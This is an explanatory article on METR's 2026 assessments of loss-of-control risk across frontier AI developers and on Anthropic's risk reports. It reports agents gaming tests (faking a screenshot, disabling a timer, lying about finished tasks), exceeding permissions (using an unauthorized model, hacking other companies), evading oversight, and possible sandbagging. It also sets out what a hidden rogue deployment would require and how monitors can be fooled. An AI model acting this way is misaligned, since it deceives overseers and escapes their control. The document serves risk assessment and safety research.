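# Assessing near-term loss-of-control risk across the frontier AI industry

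## What is an industry-wide loss-of-control assessment?

An industry-wide loss-of-control assessment is a single public judgement about whether the companies building the most capable AI systems, taken together, run a serious risk of losing control of those systems in the coming months. These companies are called frontier developers because they train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective control and that regaining control is very hard or impossible. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems, announced a plan for such assessments in November 2025 and ran the first one in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

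Most of the worry concerns AI agents. An agent is a model (a trained program) that someone has connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and set to work through a task in many steps with little supervision. An agent can delete files or spend money before anyone looks, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until someone acts on it.

### What counts as loss of control

Most definitions of loss of control describe an AI system that people can no longer steer. They differ on how lasting and how damaging the failure has to be.

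*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, limits the term "loss of control" to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. The previous edition's definition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether such cases counted.

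The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models sets a lower bar for loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which compares how different fields use the term, quotes the Code as saying that the risk comes from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording doesn't require the loss to last. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, chose a similar definition in September 2026. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that control is lost when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

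A lot hangs on the word "reliably". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, bring up a coding agent that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the Code covers this case, since the user plainly could not direct the agent. The International AI Safety Report's definition excludes it, because people had no trouble taking back control. (Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters wanted to catch such small events, as the Code elsewhere treats loss of control as a risk with significant impact on the whole EU market.)

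To bring some order into this, they reviewed 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI. Forty scenarios in them fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and 12 of the 40 were concrete enough to put a price on. Stix and colleagues then proposed three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold that they took from a US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation.
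- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario, "CyberChain Reaction", an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, though the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as can be. The example is human extinction.

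Of the 12 scenarios with cost estimates, eight fell into the bounded category, four into the strict one, and none was a deviation. The lowest estimate was roughly $30 billion. Stix and colleagues infer that deviations are not loss of control, and that no loss of control had been observed by late 2025.

The scheme is useful for distinguishing a deleted database from the end of humanity, but it has a weakness for anyone assessing risk over the next few months. It is meant to measure both severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The scenarios gave too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both. Their chart therefore cannot show an event that causes little financial damage but is hard to stop. METR's central concern is close to this: a rogue deployment, which is a set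 of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such a group might do no measurable damage for weeks. Its low cost would make it a deviation under the scheme, even though what matters for control is whether the company could find it and shut it down. Stix and colleagues partly allow for this when they note that some deviations may be early warnings and that the moment control is lost may be hard to identify.

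An assessment of what agents might do inside a handful of companies addresses active loss of control, where AI systems work against the measures meant to restrain them. It reveals little about slower, passive loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes scenarios of this kind, in which people cede control, for instance as AI systems gradually gain economic and governmental influence.

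### Why months, and why inside the companies

METR's plan doesn't specify how long "near-term" is, but METR's later publications refer to "the coming months". There is good reason not to look further ahead. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete autonomously has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, agents could manage tasks nearly twice as long after six months, and about eleven times as long after two years. From tests of today's models, evaluators can learn a fair amount about agents six months from now, but very little about agents two years from now. Any assessment therefore needs a coverage date, the last day whose models and practices it describes.

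These assessments also stand out because they examine internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. Staff use a new model to write code and run research before its public release, often for some time, so the strongest model at any given time may be one that no outsider has used. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an account of METR's first assessment, reports that agents inside the companies often have permissions comparable to those of human employees.

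A test just before release can come too late, because the model may already have had weeks of access to the company's code and computers, the access most useful to an agent trying to escape oversight. METR argued this in a January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, and events have since confirmed it. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies.

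### One model, one company, the whole industry

Evaluators usually assess whether a single model is safe enough to release. The developer needs the answer to decide on the release and on safeguards, and customers may want it too. METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was of this type, but it also considered future models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes it as an assessment of whether the new model, "or near-future models", posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. The evaluators had an AI system review GPT-5's visible reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. The review found many cases of cheating, but it also helped them conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. They also put a checklist of questions to OpenAI, and the answers raised their confidence that the results were not misleading, so their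 conclusions depended partly on what the company was willing to tell them.

A developer-level assessment covers the total risk that AI systems could slip out of control at one company over a given period. That risk depends on every model the company runs, what those models can access, how well they are monitored and how fast the company could react, so two companies running identical models could face quite different risks. The Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues makes the same point about worrying behaviour in general, which one company might escalate and fix while another might play it down to protect other priorities. The Consensus adds that audits of these organisational factors are uncommon. The most obvious user of a developer-level assessment is the company's own management, followed by the authorities that enforce existing safety duties in California and the EU.

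METR considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising than one-off assessments of a model for addressing misalignment, in which AI systems have goals that conflict with what their developers or users intend. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) states this preference without arguing for it at length, but the reason is probably timing. People who want to misuse a model generally have to wait until it is publicly available, so release is a sensible time to check for misuse. A misaligned agent's opportunities to cause harm begin when the company uses it internally, and they change whenever the company gives it new permissions or alters its monitoring, which need not coincide with a release.

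Some critics think talk of loss of control puts the blame in the wrong place. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the UN panel made the incident its first case study. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined ordinary corporate liability. The objection has force against assessments that examine only the model. It has less force against one that examines the company, because such an assessment counts weak monitoring and careless permissions as part of the risk, though it still does not decide who should be liable.

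An industry-wide assessment evaluates whether all frontier developers together pose a serious risk, and its natural readers are governments and the public. A government deciding whether to intervene learns little from a reassuring report on one company if several others run similarly capable systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warns that a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries. Developers may also share weaknesses, so that a single fault or event, known as a common cause, can produce failures at several of them at once. A common cause might look like a modest problem in each company's own assessment and a much larger one when the assessments are compared.

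According to Neal & Leroy, who advised METR on the legal arrangements, METR's first exercise produced a private report for each company and one public report summarising the findings across all of them. Each private report details that company's weaknesses. The public report is released after redaction, the removal of non-public information at a company's request.

### METR's plan of November 2025

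The idea of working at all these levels in sequence comes from METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). METR's stated goal is to regularly and comprehensively assess the near-term loss-of-control risk that the leading developers create "in aggregate". It would work with the companies to assess each one periodically "as an entity", then combine these assessments into public ones for the industry. The GPT-5 evaluation inspired this plan, which METR presented as an extension of that work to all the developers.

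At the start, the assessments would draw on four kinds of evidence:

- **Real-world impacts.** This is evidence of what AI systems have actually done outside tests, whether useful work or damage. It is hard to dismiss, but it arrives late and depends on somebody noticing.
- **Capability evaluations of the most advanced models.** Evaluators set tasks and record which ones the models can complete. The results are measurable and comparable, though a model may do better or worse in real conditions than on a test.
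- **Extrapolation.** Measurements describe models that already exist, so any statement about the coming months has to extend a trend or reason from one. The forecast is only as good as the assumption that the trend will continue.
- **Information requested from the companies.** Outsiders cannot observe how a company uses its unreleased models or how it monitors them. They have to ask, and a company taking part voluntarily can decline to answer.

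This list includes little evidence about what agents are inclined to do. Capability evaluations show what an agent could manage, but they don't directly measure whether it would try to escape control. To judge that, an assessor following the plan would have to rely on incidents and on whatever the companies report from their own observations. METR seems to have been aware of the gap, since in the same document it listed systematic tracking of unintended model behaviour as further work it hoped to begin in 2026.

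Inclination matters because capability alone does not produce loss of control. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) names three conditions that would all have to hold: AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, be inclined to use that capability, and be deployed where they have the opportunity to do so. METR similarly considers means (what agents are able to do), motive (whether they would try it) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against existing safeguards).

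### What experts thought at the start of 2026

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 just as METR was beginning its first assessment, is the best available statement of expert opinion at the time. It judged that current AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control", and said explicitly that they posed no immediate risk of this kind.

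The grounds mostly concerned capability. Agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model copied what it treated as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Some models had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it, but in artificial settings, and they typically failed in basic ways or were caught. Loss of control would require combining many such abilities over long periods in the real world.

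The experts disagreed about the future. Some thought outcomes as extreme as human extinction were plausible. Others expected that AI systems would never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to the report, they disagreed because they had different expectations about how capable AI will become, how it will behave and where people will deploy it.

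One of the grounds, that agents cannot sustain long work, soon became doubtful. According to the report's summary of recent progress, agents can reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. By June, METR was describing agents that finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, at least where progress is easy to verify. The two statements measure slightly different things, since the first is about reliable completion and the second is limited to favourable tasks, but the second still casts clear doubt on the claim.

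The overall judgement lasted longer, at least on paper. In July the Singapore Consensus, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, still called current capabilities insufficient for loss of control. It cites the February report for this, so it adds little independent support. It also acknowledges that assessing the risk is "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". In September Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel and chair of the February report, said that the three conditions "all came together" in the Hugging Face break-in, in a real system outside the laboratory.

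This is partly a reversal and partly a difference in definition. The panel's standard is that humans must be able to direct and constrain an AI system reliably. By that standard, control failed for a time, because the agents pursued a goal nobody had given them and had both the ability and the opportunity to act on it. But people stopped the incident, so control was not lost by the February report's stricter standard, which counts control as lost only if it cannot be regained at a bearable cost.

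## What did the first assessment across four companies do and find?

METR's first exercise covered February and March 2026, and METR published the results on 19 May as its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR work with their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how their staff use them. The main result, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from a company that was actively looking, or keep it running if the company was determined to shut it down.

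METR describes the exercise as a pilot. In the announcements collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR says it focused on agents "intentionally causing harm within an AI company". That includes an agent that secretly runs copies of itself on the company's computers, but not accidents, people misusing a model, or whatever happens once customers start using it.

METR split the problem into means, motive and opportunity. An agent needs all three to go rogue, so an assessor who can firmly rule out one doesn't need to settle the others. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), podcast host Rob Wiblin explains that until this year means was easy to rule out. Agents were too unreliable to go rogue successfully, so it hardly mattered whether they wanted to or had an easy opportunity. Wiblin thinks this argument no longer holds up well, or at least now depends on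 companies taking active countermeasures.

The split is convenient, but the answers depend on each other. Whether agents have the means to start a rogue deployment always depends partly on how hard the company makes it, since even a clumsy agent can succeed where nobody is watching and good defences can stop a skilled one.

### Means

To find out what internal agents could do, METR used:

- information from the companies about how they use agents internally;
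- six benchmarks (four of METR's own and two from elsewhere), along with research on how benchmark scores translate to real work;
- eight open-ended challenge tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight;
- public information about how AI systems perform in the real world;
- notable absences of evidence, meaning things that observers would expect to have seen if agents were more capable than they appear.

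The companies described heavy use of AI. Secure AI Now quotes Google as reporting AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code", and Anthropic as saying that its researchers now spend more time reviewing and directing agents than writing code. Such statements are better evidence of how much access AI has than of how capable it is, because a company can have AI write nearly all its code while people still make every decision that matters.

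The benchmarks are more informative about ability. METR developed one of them, MirrorCode, with the research group Epoch AI. In it, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. METR reports that current agents can complete such tasks even when they would take a person weeks. Agents did similarly well at finding security vulnerabilities and at making programs run faster.

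In all of these tasks, progress is easy to check. An agent rebuilding a program can run its copy, compare the output with the original's, fix what differs and try again repeatedly. METR calls this hill-climbing. Agents did much worse when mistakes had serious consequences or feedback was slow, and METR found them notably weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

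Wiblin illustrates the weakness with two business cases. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, had four days of internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of four runs. In a separate experiment by the company Andon Labs, an AI system running a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Neither case is strong evidence. Four runs are few, and plenty of competent people would also fail to make a profit in four days. The shop is a better example, since a person would be unlikely to make that mistake.

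Other evidence bears more directly on rogue deployments. METR took 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around a company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. The set is small, so a model that could pick correctly 60% of the time would still score 50% or less about one time in six. But choosing between strategies that someone else has written down should be easier than inventing a good one. The result also fits how agents behaved when they tried to hide something. According to 80,000 Hours, they encoded suspicious commands in ways that made the commands stand out more, or gave incoherent justifications.

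This is why METR reached different answers for small and large deployments. According to Wiblin, a minimal deployment requires an agent to obtain roughly the computing power that its human user could access, set up machines to run agents on it, and hide this from a user who isn't looking closely. These are mostly engineering tasks, and METR judged that agents could manage them at all four companies. A lasting deployment is a different kind of task, because the agent would have to work out what is monitoring it, keep its login credentials valid, and set up backup copies and communicate with them without leaving traces in cloud logs or billing records. If someone investigated, all of those records would have to be consistent. The agent couldn't practise this by trial and error inside the company, because its first serious mistake may end the attempt.

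The upper limit on the risk therefore depends largely on one weakness, agents' poor judgement in situations that give little feedback. AI companies are working hard to remove this weakness because it also makes agents less useful to customers.

### Motive

The exercise went well beyond the 2025 plan in studying what agents are inclined to do. METR collected incidents from public documents such as system cards (developers' reports on new models), from the companies' private reports, and from its own tests, where agents often cheated. It charted each incident by how far the agent had overstepped its instructions and how deceptive it had been. METR also looked at the incentives that the companies' training creates and at the companies' own attempts to provoke misbehaviour. Some of these attempts used "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it.

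Secure AI Now counts 44 incidents. In one, an agent faked a screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished the job. In another, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened its stated margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspiciously precise. A third agent, which had to make a program run faster, instead tampered with the test by disabling the timer.

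How often does this happen? The published figures range widely because they measure different things:

- On the hardest evaluation tasks, 16% of apparently successful runs involved cheating. This leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed, so it isn't the rate at which agents try.
- On one programming task, once METR had made it hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.
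- OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 says that the model lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. Its predecessor did so in 7%.

The high rates of cheating come from tasks that were very hard or impossible, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to ordinary work. Wiblin notes that companies report much less cheating overall in their system cards. The figure still matters because developers are giving agents harder and harder tasks, and people have the most trouble checking the results of those tasks.

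Wiblin describes how cheating on tasks could lead to a rogue deployment. Developers usually limit an agent's computing power, and an agent that runs out may fail its task. Because training has strongly rewarded it for appearing to succeed, it could take extra resources in order to finish. Something close to this has already happened on a small scale. Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit. It acknowledged the instruction but noted that the scoring checked only the final output, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead.

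METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to complete the task or appear to have done so. However, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Secure AI Now argues that the gap between cheating to finish a task and subverting oversight to stay autonomous is "a gap in capability". There also seems to be a gap in motive, because an agent that wants computing power for an afternoon's work has no obvious reason to keep it afterwards, or to resist being switched off once the work is done. The gap in motive may well shrink as tasks get longer, since an agent with a month-long assignment would have a reason to hold on to its resources for a month.

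The lack of reported power-seeking incidents is more reassuring if such incidents would be likely to come to light. Suppose that, if agents were making such attempts, there would be an 80% chance of someone noticing and reporting at least one. Hearing of none would then cut the odds that it was happening by a factor of five. If the chance of a report were only 10%, hearing of none would cut the odds by just a tenth. METR's findings on means suggest that agents are bad at hiding what they do, so they would tend to get caught. But the lack of reports will become less informative as agents get stealthier, because an agent that hides its attempts well looks the same to observers as one that makes none.

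### The low weight on propensity benchmarks

METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks and synthetic demonstrations, two kinds of evidence that feature heavily in public debate about AI risk. Propensity benchmarks measure how often a model misbehaves across a fixed set of scenarios. In synthetic demonstrations, researchers construct situations to show that a model can be led to do something alarming, such as sabotaging its own replacement.

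The obvious worry is that both are artificial. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is a test, and a model that behaves badly in a contrived story may be playing along with the story. An evaluator can thus explain away either result. METR already had doubts of this sort in October 2025, when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. METR thought that Anthropic's conclusions about the model's propensity for misaligned actions might be overconfident. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's evaluations making this obvious. (METR still considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.)

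However, METR learns of an incident only if someone notices it and passes it on, so a company that looks harder for incidents may appear to have worse models. Incidents are also rarely reported with the total number of agent runs, so 44 incidents could come from thousands of runs or many millions. Benchmarks are less prone to both problems because evaluators can run the same scenarios on every company's models and repeat them six months later.

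METR's choice was surely right for the finding that agents cheat to finish hard tasks. Agents cheated repeatedly in tasks where they were simply trying to get a result, so a benchmark score would have added little. The case is weaker for the finding about long-term power. Very few agents have ever had a realistic chance to gain lasting power, which partly explains the absence of real incidents. Evaluators can observe how agents respond to such a chance only in artificial scenarios. A good result there proves little, for the reasons METR emphasizes, but a bad one would at least be a warning, and METR might have done better to treat good and bad results differently.

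### Opportunity

Agents often have much the same permissions as employees, but METR wasn't aware of any company that strictly required human oversight of agents' actions, according to Secure AI Now. One hard barrier is that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to a model's weights, so an agent would have to persuade or deceive someone else to get them. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Wiblin knew of none at Meta. For most other actions, safety depends on the company noticing what an agent is doing and responding quickly.

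METR's most encouraging finding on this point was that the most advanced models relied on visible reasoning for hard tasks. These models do a limited amount of computation for each word they produce, so to work through a long problem they have to write down intermediate results and read them back. METR concluded from information about the models' architecture that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them out. METR also tested the models on four benchmarks without allowing them to reason in writing.

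This shows that the reasoning text has to exist, but not that it is honest. If a developer trains a model to produce reasoning that looks good to a reader, the model might learn to leave out anything incriminating. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, and METR ran experiments on how misleading it can be. The statements are reassuring only as far as one trusts the companies, and training can also have unintended side effects.

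Earlier experiments suggest how useful a model's reasoning can be to monitors. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes work in which a model had to solve a PhD-level problem in one science while convincing an automated monitor that it was working in another. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning were highly effective, largely because it nearly always included a prominent statement of the plan for evading them. Later models may not reveal their plans so openly.

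The companies' actual monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but METR found that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A rogue agent would still have to get past them many times. If each suspicious action had a 2% chance of being discovered, an agent that took 100 of them would have about an 87% chance of being caught. This assumes that the chances are independent, and an agent that switched off the monitor with its first action would be much less likely to be caught. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that a misaligned model taking rogue actions at Anthropic would be caught within a few days, or weeks at most, and that the company could then identify and reverse most of what it had done. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for each of the other three companies, and there's no reason to think the figure would be the same.

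### What the conclusion bounds

METR concluded that agents deployed inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. However, they could not hide one "of significant scale against an active investigation by the company" or keep one running through a "high-priority effort" to end it. METR also forecast that more robust deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months, so it did not intend the judgement to last long.

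Some retellings go further. The 80,000 Hours summary drops "plausibly" and describes models starting rogue deployments "in pursuit of their own independent goals". Wiblin's own explanation, that agents grab resources to finish tasks people set them, is closer to what METR found.

METR found that agents at these four companies could start a minimal rogue deployment. This is a first step towards loss of control but doesn't amount to it, because the company can end the deployment once it knows about it. Agents could not yet create a deployment that the company couldn't find even if it searched, or couldn't stop even if it tried, which would be much closer to loss of control.

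But both limits depend on the company acting. An investigation starts only if somebody suspects something, and a high-priority shutdown requires managers who are willing to interrupt valuable work. METR's conclusion doesn't settle what would happen to a medium-sized deployment that nobody had a reason to look for. It also doesn't exclude harm that an agent does quickly, before anyone responds, or sabotage of the company's research that involves no separate deployment. It doesn't extend to developers that didn't take part, such as xAI and DeepSeek.

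METR says that its broad access allowed it to bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. The claim has some merit, since METR could examine models, monitoring and internal use together instead of guessing at two of them. But some of those caveats are now part of the conclusion itself, in phrases such as "active investigation" and "high-priority effort". A government that wanted to rely on the result would first need to know whether each company would make that effort.

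The conclusion is also a judgement in words, with no probability attached. "Plausibly" here means that agents might be able and inclined to start a rogue deployment, but it doesn't specify how often one would try. If a company starts 100,000 agent runs a day, a rate of one attempt per million runs would produce an attempt every ten days, while a rate of one per billion would produce one every 27 years. Both rates are compatible with METR's wording, and an evaluator with a few thousand test runs could not tell them apart.

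That is a fair reason for not giving a number, since any number would have been largely a guess. But other people can check and dispute the assumptions behind a stated probability, and compare it with the next one. If METR's next assessment finds robust deployments "substantially more plausible", readers won't know whether the risk has doubled or increased a hundredfold.

The reassuring half of the judgement is much easier to refute than the worrying half. A single large rogue deployment that survived a determined effort to shut it down at one of the four companies in early 2026 would have refuted it. The worrying half, that an agent plausibly could have started a rogue deployment in those months, could be true even if none ever did.

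## How is the risk at a single developer judged?

Any judgement about the whole industry depends on judgements about single companies. In METR's four-company exercise, the outside assessor gathered the evidence and wrote the conclusions. Alternatively, a company can write an argument that the risk from its own systems is low, and an outsider can review it. The company then chooses the threats, the definitions and most of the evidence.

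Anthropic has the fullest public record of such arguments, with three main reports between October 2025 and August 2026. Other companies mostly publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and system cards for individual models. METR has also evaluated OpenAI models before release, most recently GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its June progress report (METR, 2026). Readers can learn a good deal from these documents about a company's rules or about one model, but much less about the total risk from everything the company runs. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) found that the public record describes monitoring and access controls fairly fully but often omits who keeps the underlying policies up to date.

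### The 2025 pilot: three claims about one model

Anthropic (2025) published its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025. It covers "sabotage risk", the risk that a model takes misaligned actions on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and it gave three general reasons:

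- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone told it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic then examined nine pathways to catastrophe. In one, a model plants hidden flaws in code to help its successors. In another, it copies itself to outside computers. For each pathway, Anthropic considered how much reassurance it could take from the model's limits, its apparent goals, and the company's ability to detect and respond to bad behaviour.

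Some evidence on concealment came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a harmless main task and a secret harmful one while a monitor watches. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it never managed to avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic admitted it wasn't highly confident it had drawn out the model's full ability.

Poor test results may give false reassurance, because a deceptive model might do badly on purpose (researchers call this sandbagging). Anthropic thought this very unlikely, partly because a model that looks unreliable gets less access and so has fewer chances to do harm. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disputes that reason, because a misaligned model might prefer to look weak while it waits for a better opportunity or a more powerful successor.

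METR graded each claim on its reasoning and its evidence, and recorded whether it agreed. It agreed with the overall conclusion and found no issue severe enough to overturn it. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had improved its report.

One of METR's minor complaints, which later mattered a great deal, was that Anthropic should make clearer which evidence was so critical that the conclusion would change if it proved wrong. Anthropic did say that it relied on the model's limited capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and incomplete monitoring and security. It wrote that weakening any one of these could increase the risk substantially, but it did not say how much its conclusion depended on each.

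### February 2026: a sound rating on poor evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) extended the analysis beyond sabotage to other catastrophic risks, including those from AI that automates research and development (R&D). The sabotage argument now opened with what Anthropic expected based on experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, rather than with the model's unreliability. It then gave the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits of how a model tends to behave.

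Anthropic rated the R&D risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models "very low", and cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in May and criticized the survey for having too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR added that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up AI research a great deal before automating it fully.

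METR agreed with the rating because better evidence had come in since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, so a reader in February could not have known from the report that the rating would hold up.

By April, Anthropic was shifting its wording, calling the overall risk "very low, but higher than for" earlier models in a risk document on a newer model. It had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, active attempts by earlier versions of the model to conceal what they were doing.

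### The August 2026 argument, step by step

The third report came out on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. It was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The most capable models it covered were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which Anthropic described as somewhat more capable and intended for internal use only.

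Anthropic built a formal model of misalignment risk for its August *Risk Report* (2026). Its definition of misalignment is unusual because it applies to a single computation rather than to a whole AI model. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). The definition excludes honest mistakes but includes computations that nobody can observe.

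The quantity of interest is the catastrophic harm that one should expect from all such computations, after safeguards have prevented what they can. Anthropic estimates it like this:

1. It sets aside misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately, for example by tampering with training data, and argues that this risk is low.
2. It sets aside harm through any route other than eight listed pathways, and argues that this is low too. The eight are those of the 2025 pilot, minus leaks by a model trying to damage its developer. In 2025 Anthropic had found that pathway the hardest to rule out, though also the furthest from direct catastrophe.
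3. It divides what remains into three kinds. Known misalignment is what Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing ought to reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.
4. For each kind, it multiplies three factors: the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.
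5. It adds up the results.

The risk from each kind is R = P × H × U, where P is the probability, H is the harm and U is the fraction not prevented. Anthropic rates the factors roughly as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability (P) | Harm if it occurs (H) | Fraction not prevented (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
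| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, for P and H together | Included with P | Low |

Every row has at least one low factor, so the factors in each row multiply to a small number. Anthropic can therefore acknowledge that its models are misaligned in known ways and still rate the risk as low.

### What Anthropic measured and what it judged

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the argument claim by claim and points out that the sum and the products are accounting identities. They are true by definition, so the result depends entirely on the ratings.

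Some of the ratings draw on measurements. Anthropic tested how well its models can reason without writing the reasoning down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, or misbehave selectively. The models did poorly, and the company concluded they were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on.

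Anthropic also measured its monitoring. For most staff using the most common agent set-ups, one Claude model reads every response that includes extended reasoning. A newer Claude model reads prompts and responses for a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in the most common coding set-ups. A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. The filter reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real problems.

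No comparable measurement exists for how likely it is that severe misalignment has gone undetected, how much harm it would do, or how complete the list of pathways is, so Anthropic had to judge these.

For example, Anthropic supports the "very low" rating for unknown pervasive misalignment with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, its review of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic says that each of these makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". That is fair if they are independent, since four independent pieces of evidence that each halve the odds would cut them by a factor of 16. But if all four assume that Anthropic would have noticed a problem, together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one alone.

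Many of Anthropic's risk ratings depend to a large extent on its models lacking strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that if the models do have them, many of its other claims fail too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance that the models lack these capabilities, and that in this case there is a 1% chance of pervasive misalignment and safeguards would miss 40% of the harm. The risk in this case is 1% times 40%, or 0.4%. In the remaining 5% of cases, suppose the chance of misalignment is 20% and safeguards would miss 90% of the harm, which gives a risk of 18%. Weighted by their likelihood, the two cases contribute 0.38% and 0.9%. About 70% of the total risk would then come from the case that Anthropic considers unlikely, and ratings based only on the likely case would leave it out.

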